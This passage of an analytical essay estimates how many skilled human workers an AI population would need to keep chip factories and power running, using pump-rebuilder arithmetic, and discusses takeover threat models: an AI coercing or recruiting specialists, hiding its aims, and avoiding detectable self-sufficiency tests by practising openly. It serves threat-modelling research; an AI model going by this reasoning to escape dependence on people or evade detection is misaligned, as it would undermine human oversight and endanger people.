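The chip factories use 560 vacuum pumps, each of which fails about once every four years, so 140 fail in a typical year. A specialist can rebuild 50 a year, so three can rebuild 150, which is just enough. There are also 60 spare pumps.

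Now one of the three retires. The headcount falls from 10,500 to 10,499. The other two can rebuild only 100 pumps a year, so the stock of spares falls by 40 a year. In general, if a trade has s spares, its equipment needs u repairs a year and the remaining specialists can do c of them, the spares last

s / (u − c)

years, which here is 60/40, or 1.5. Training a replacement takes four years, leaving a gap of 2.5 years in which failed pumps stay broken. By the end of it, about 75 of the 560 would be out of action. If a production line can't run without all of its pumps, much more than that share of chip production could stop.

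The AI can't close the gap by moving people from elsewhere, because even if it trained a hundred directed workers instead of one, the first would still take four years to be ready. Mirror polishers are an even smaller trade and take longer to train, but they are less of a worry because spare mirrors would last until a new polisher was ready. The weakest trade, which need not be the smallest, is the one whose spares would run out longest before a replacement finished training.

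The AI could guard against the loss of rebuilders in several ordinary ways. A stock of 160 spare pumps would cover the loss of one rebuilder for the whole four years, and 560, one for every pump in use, would cover the loss of all three. The AI could also start training a fourth person now, switch to a pump that is easier to rebuild, or accept a smaller industry, since two rebuilders can keep about 400 pumps running permanently. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to machines in space. According to the paper, an off-Earth industry would develop in stages and at first depend on Earth for precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts.

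### How much skill direction would have to replace

If AI direction could fully replace skill, the 500 specialists would be 500 more directed workers. When a pump rebuilder retired, the AI could direct someone else to do the work the next morning. Headcount would then be a fair measure of the AI's dependence on people, and the main limits would be travel and the number of workers.

Partial replacement could be nearly as good as full replacement or almost useless, depending on the stock of spares. Suppose one specialist leaves and the spares last 18 months. If AI direction cuts a rebuilder's training from four years to 18 months, the new rebuilder is ready just as the spares run out, and nothing stops. If it cuts training only to two years, there is a six-month gap. If all three specialists left together, the spares would last only about five months, and training would have to be shorter than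 that. Such large reductions are believable if most of the four years goes on learning what can go wrong with a pump, which an AI could teach, but much less likely if the time goes on learning to seat a seal by touch.

Partial automation can also make a trade more fragile. If robots take over 90% of pump rebuilding, there may be too little work left to train apprentices, and the trade shrinks to a few ageing experts in the hardest repairs. The AI then needs fewer people, but they are harder to replace. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) suggests that humans could face the same shortage after an attack that uses hijacked robots. If robots had taken over much of the repair work, trained people to repair the damage might be scarce.

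If direction hardly replaces skill, the 10,000 directed workers contribute little beyond fetching, carrying and swapping modules, which robots will probably do soon anyway. The real milestone would then be an AI population that still needs 500 specialists with years of training, plus enough trainees to replace them as they leave. AI would still help by answering questions and designing fixtures. But the number of specialists needed would fall only as fast as robots acquired their manual skill, and the weaker milestone would arrive not much earlier than self-sufficiency.

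### Willingness and coercion

Lee said he hoped that people would not put up with being directed by an AI-run society. If they refused, the effect would depend on how many people the AI needed and how easily it could replace those who refused.

Suppose one person in a thousand would knowingly help an AI that was trying to take power. Out of about eight billion people, that is eight million, far more than the 10,000 directed workers in the example. But if each of the 40 specialist trades has 3,000 members worldwide, a trade would contain three willing people on average, and the chance that all 40 contain at least one is only about 13%. An AI that needs specialists therefore has much less room to select for willingness than one that can direct untrained people.

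Cotra cares about the headcount because of this kind of risk. She told Lee that, for threat modelling, it matters whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it is down to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep the AI running. AI Impacts argues that in today's industry, an AI might enslave or persuade everyone with the skills it needs, but they live all over the world, and winning over all of them would be much harder than winning over a small chosen group.

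Coercion also works less well on skilled people. A worker forced to carry boxes can do little harm without the AI noticing, but a welder under threat can leave a gap inside a joint that looks sound, and a pump rebuilder can fit a seal that will fail in six months. The AI would have to test everything they made, and in some trades only these specialists know how to test the work.

Many people, though, may never have to decide whether they are willing to work for AI systems. People already run power stations and chip factories for wages, and most of them have no reason to ask which AI systems use the electricity. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Dependence on human labour is therefore much better protection against extinction than against loss of control. People could withhold their labour, but this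 would work only if enough of them realised what was happening and stopped work together. Directed workers would have less leverage than specialists, because the AI could replace them in a morning.

Even the protection against extinction has limits. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, describes a 2025 analysis of how an AI might wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. His team concluded that it would need four things:

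- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people, since it would have to finish the job after society collapsed

Self-sufficiency is roughly the fourth. An AI that only had to outlast the last survivors could manage with stored fuel and spare parts, so it would need less than Cotra's definition requires. AI Impacts adds that the argument from dependence assumes an AI with long-term goals, which would have a reason to preserve itself.

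The same post argues that a cautious AI would have to test its ability to make chips and run a power grid before it could safely do without people, and that people could detect such tests much more easily than deception. A commenter objected that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's position and so misses obvious ways around some of them. The objection seems fair, because an AI that already ran an automated chip factory for its owners would practise chipmaking openly every day and would have no need for a secret test that people might detect.

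### Mapping the production chain

In the debate, Cotra called for a detailed map of AI production that records what people and robots do at each step, starting with how physically automated TSMC and the power industry are. It would show how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of millions, and how many people could die today without affecting that population. Repeating the count over time would show whether automation is progressing as she expects. Lee would watch humanoid robots, especially their numbers, cost and ease of repair, because he thinks specialised machines could do 95% to 99% of a job and still leave people essential.

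No complete map of this kind seems to be public yet, but the supply chain is partly charted. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map from 2026, traces the chain through ten layers, from quartz and copper mines to AI services. It covers 109 stages, 213 dependencies between stages and 394 sites. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The map also shows capacity shortages, including order backlogs of several years for large transformers, so spares would be especially important if a transformer failed.

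Globaia describes where the chain is fragile but doesn't count workers or measure automation. Its figures suggest that the hypothetical 500 specialists would be too few. If each of the 109 stages needed four trades that no other stage used, there would be 436 trades, with barely more than one specialist in each. The 10,000 directed workers, spread over 394 sites, would average about 25 per site. If they worked 40-hour weeks and the sites ran around the clock, six would be on duty at any time. Many of the sites are offices that could close, but the map also treats power grids as a single stage, and grids need workers across whole countries.

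Headcounts exist for parts of the chain. TSMC has 83,825 employees and expects more than 100,000 by the end of 2026, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. That is eight times as many people as in the whole invented case, though it includes those who design processes, sell capacity or build new plants. A company executive's description of the pandemic gives a hint of the smallest possible crew. Each plant has 2,000 to 5,000 machines, but only the equipment engineers had to be there in person, as Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* reports. So the work that had to be done on site was skilled work on machines, which is among the hardest for a directed worker to take over.

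Two other studies cover related questions, but neither tries to estimate the smallest workforce that could keep the AI systems running. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assesses whether the United States can find enough skilled tradespeople for its AI infrastructure up to 2030, under several scenarios for how fast the industry grows. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) use factory building times and the supply of components to estimate plausible production rates for several kinds of robot, which could substitute for human workers.

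The hardest part of the mapping may be deciding where the chain ends. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that one part of the hardware chain is difficult to trace because it has so many components. At the extreme, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* claims that the robots and factories would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy.

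Ordinary economic statistics would not be enough to work out how many people an AI population would need. Suppose a transformer factory employs 1,000 people and sells 5% of its output to data centres. Input-output accounting would assign 50 of its workers to AI. But 50 people couldn't make transformers on their own, and keeping one production line open might take 300. For some other suppliers, the same method would overstate the number, because the AI population could use warehouse stock for years without needing any of the workers. A useful map of the supply chain would therefore have to record the smallest crew that can keep each stage running, how long its people take to train, and how long the next stage can last on stored supplies.

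The count would also have to separate the people who sustain the present AI population from those who are expanding it. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) reports that TSMC is building 25 plants in 2026 and still can't meet demand. Existing chips would keep running without the crews building these plants. But once the plants open, they will need equipment engineers, so the number of people the AI population depends on may well rise for some years before automation brings it down.
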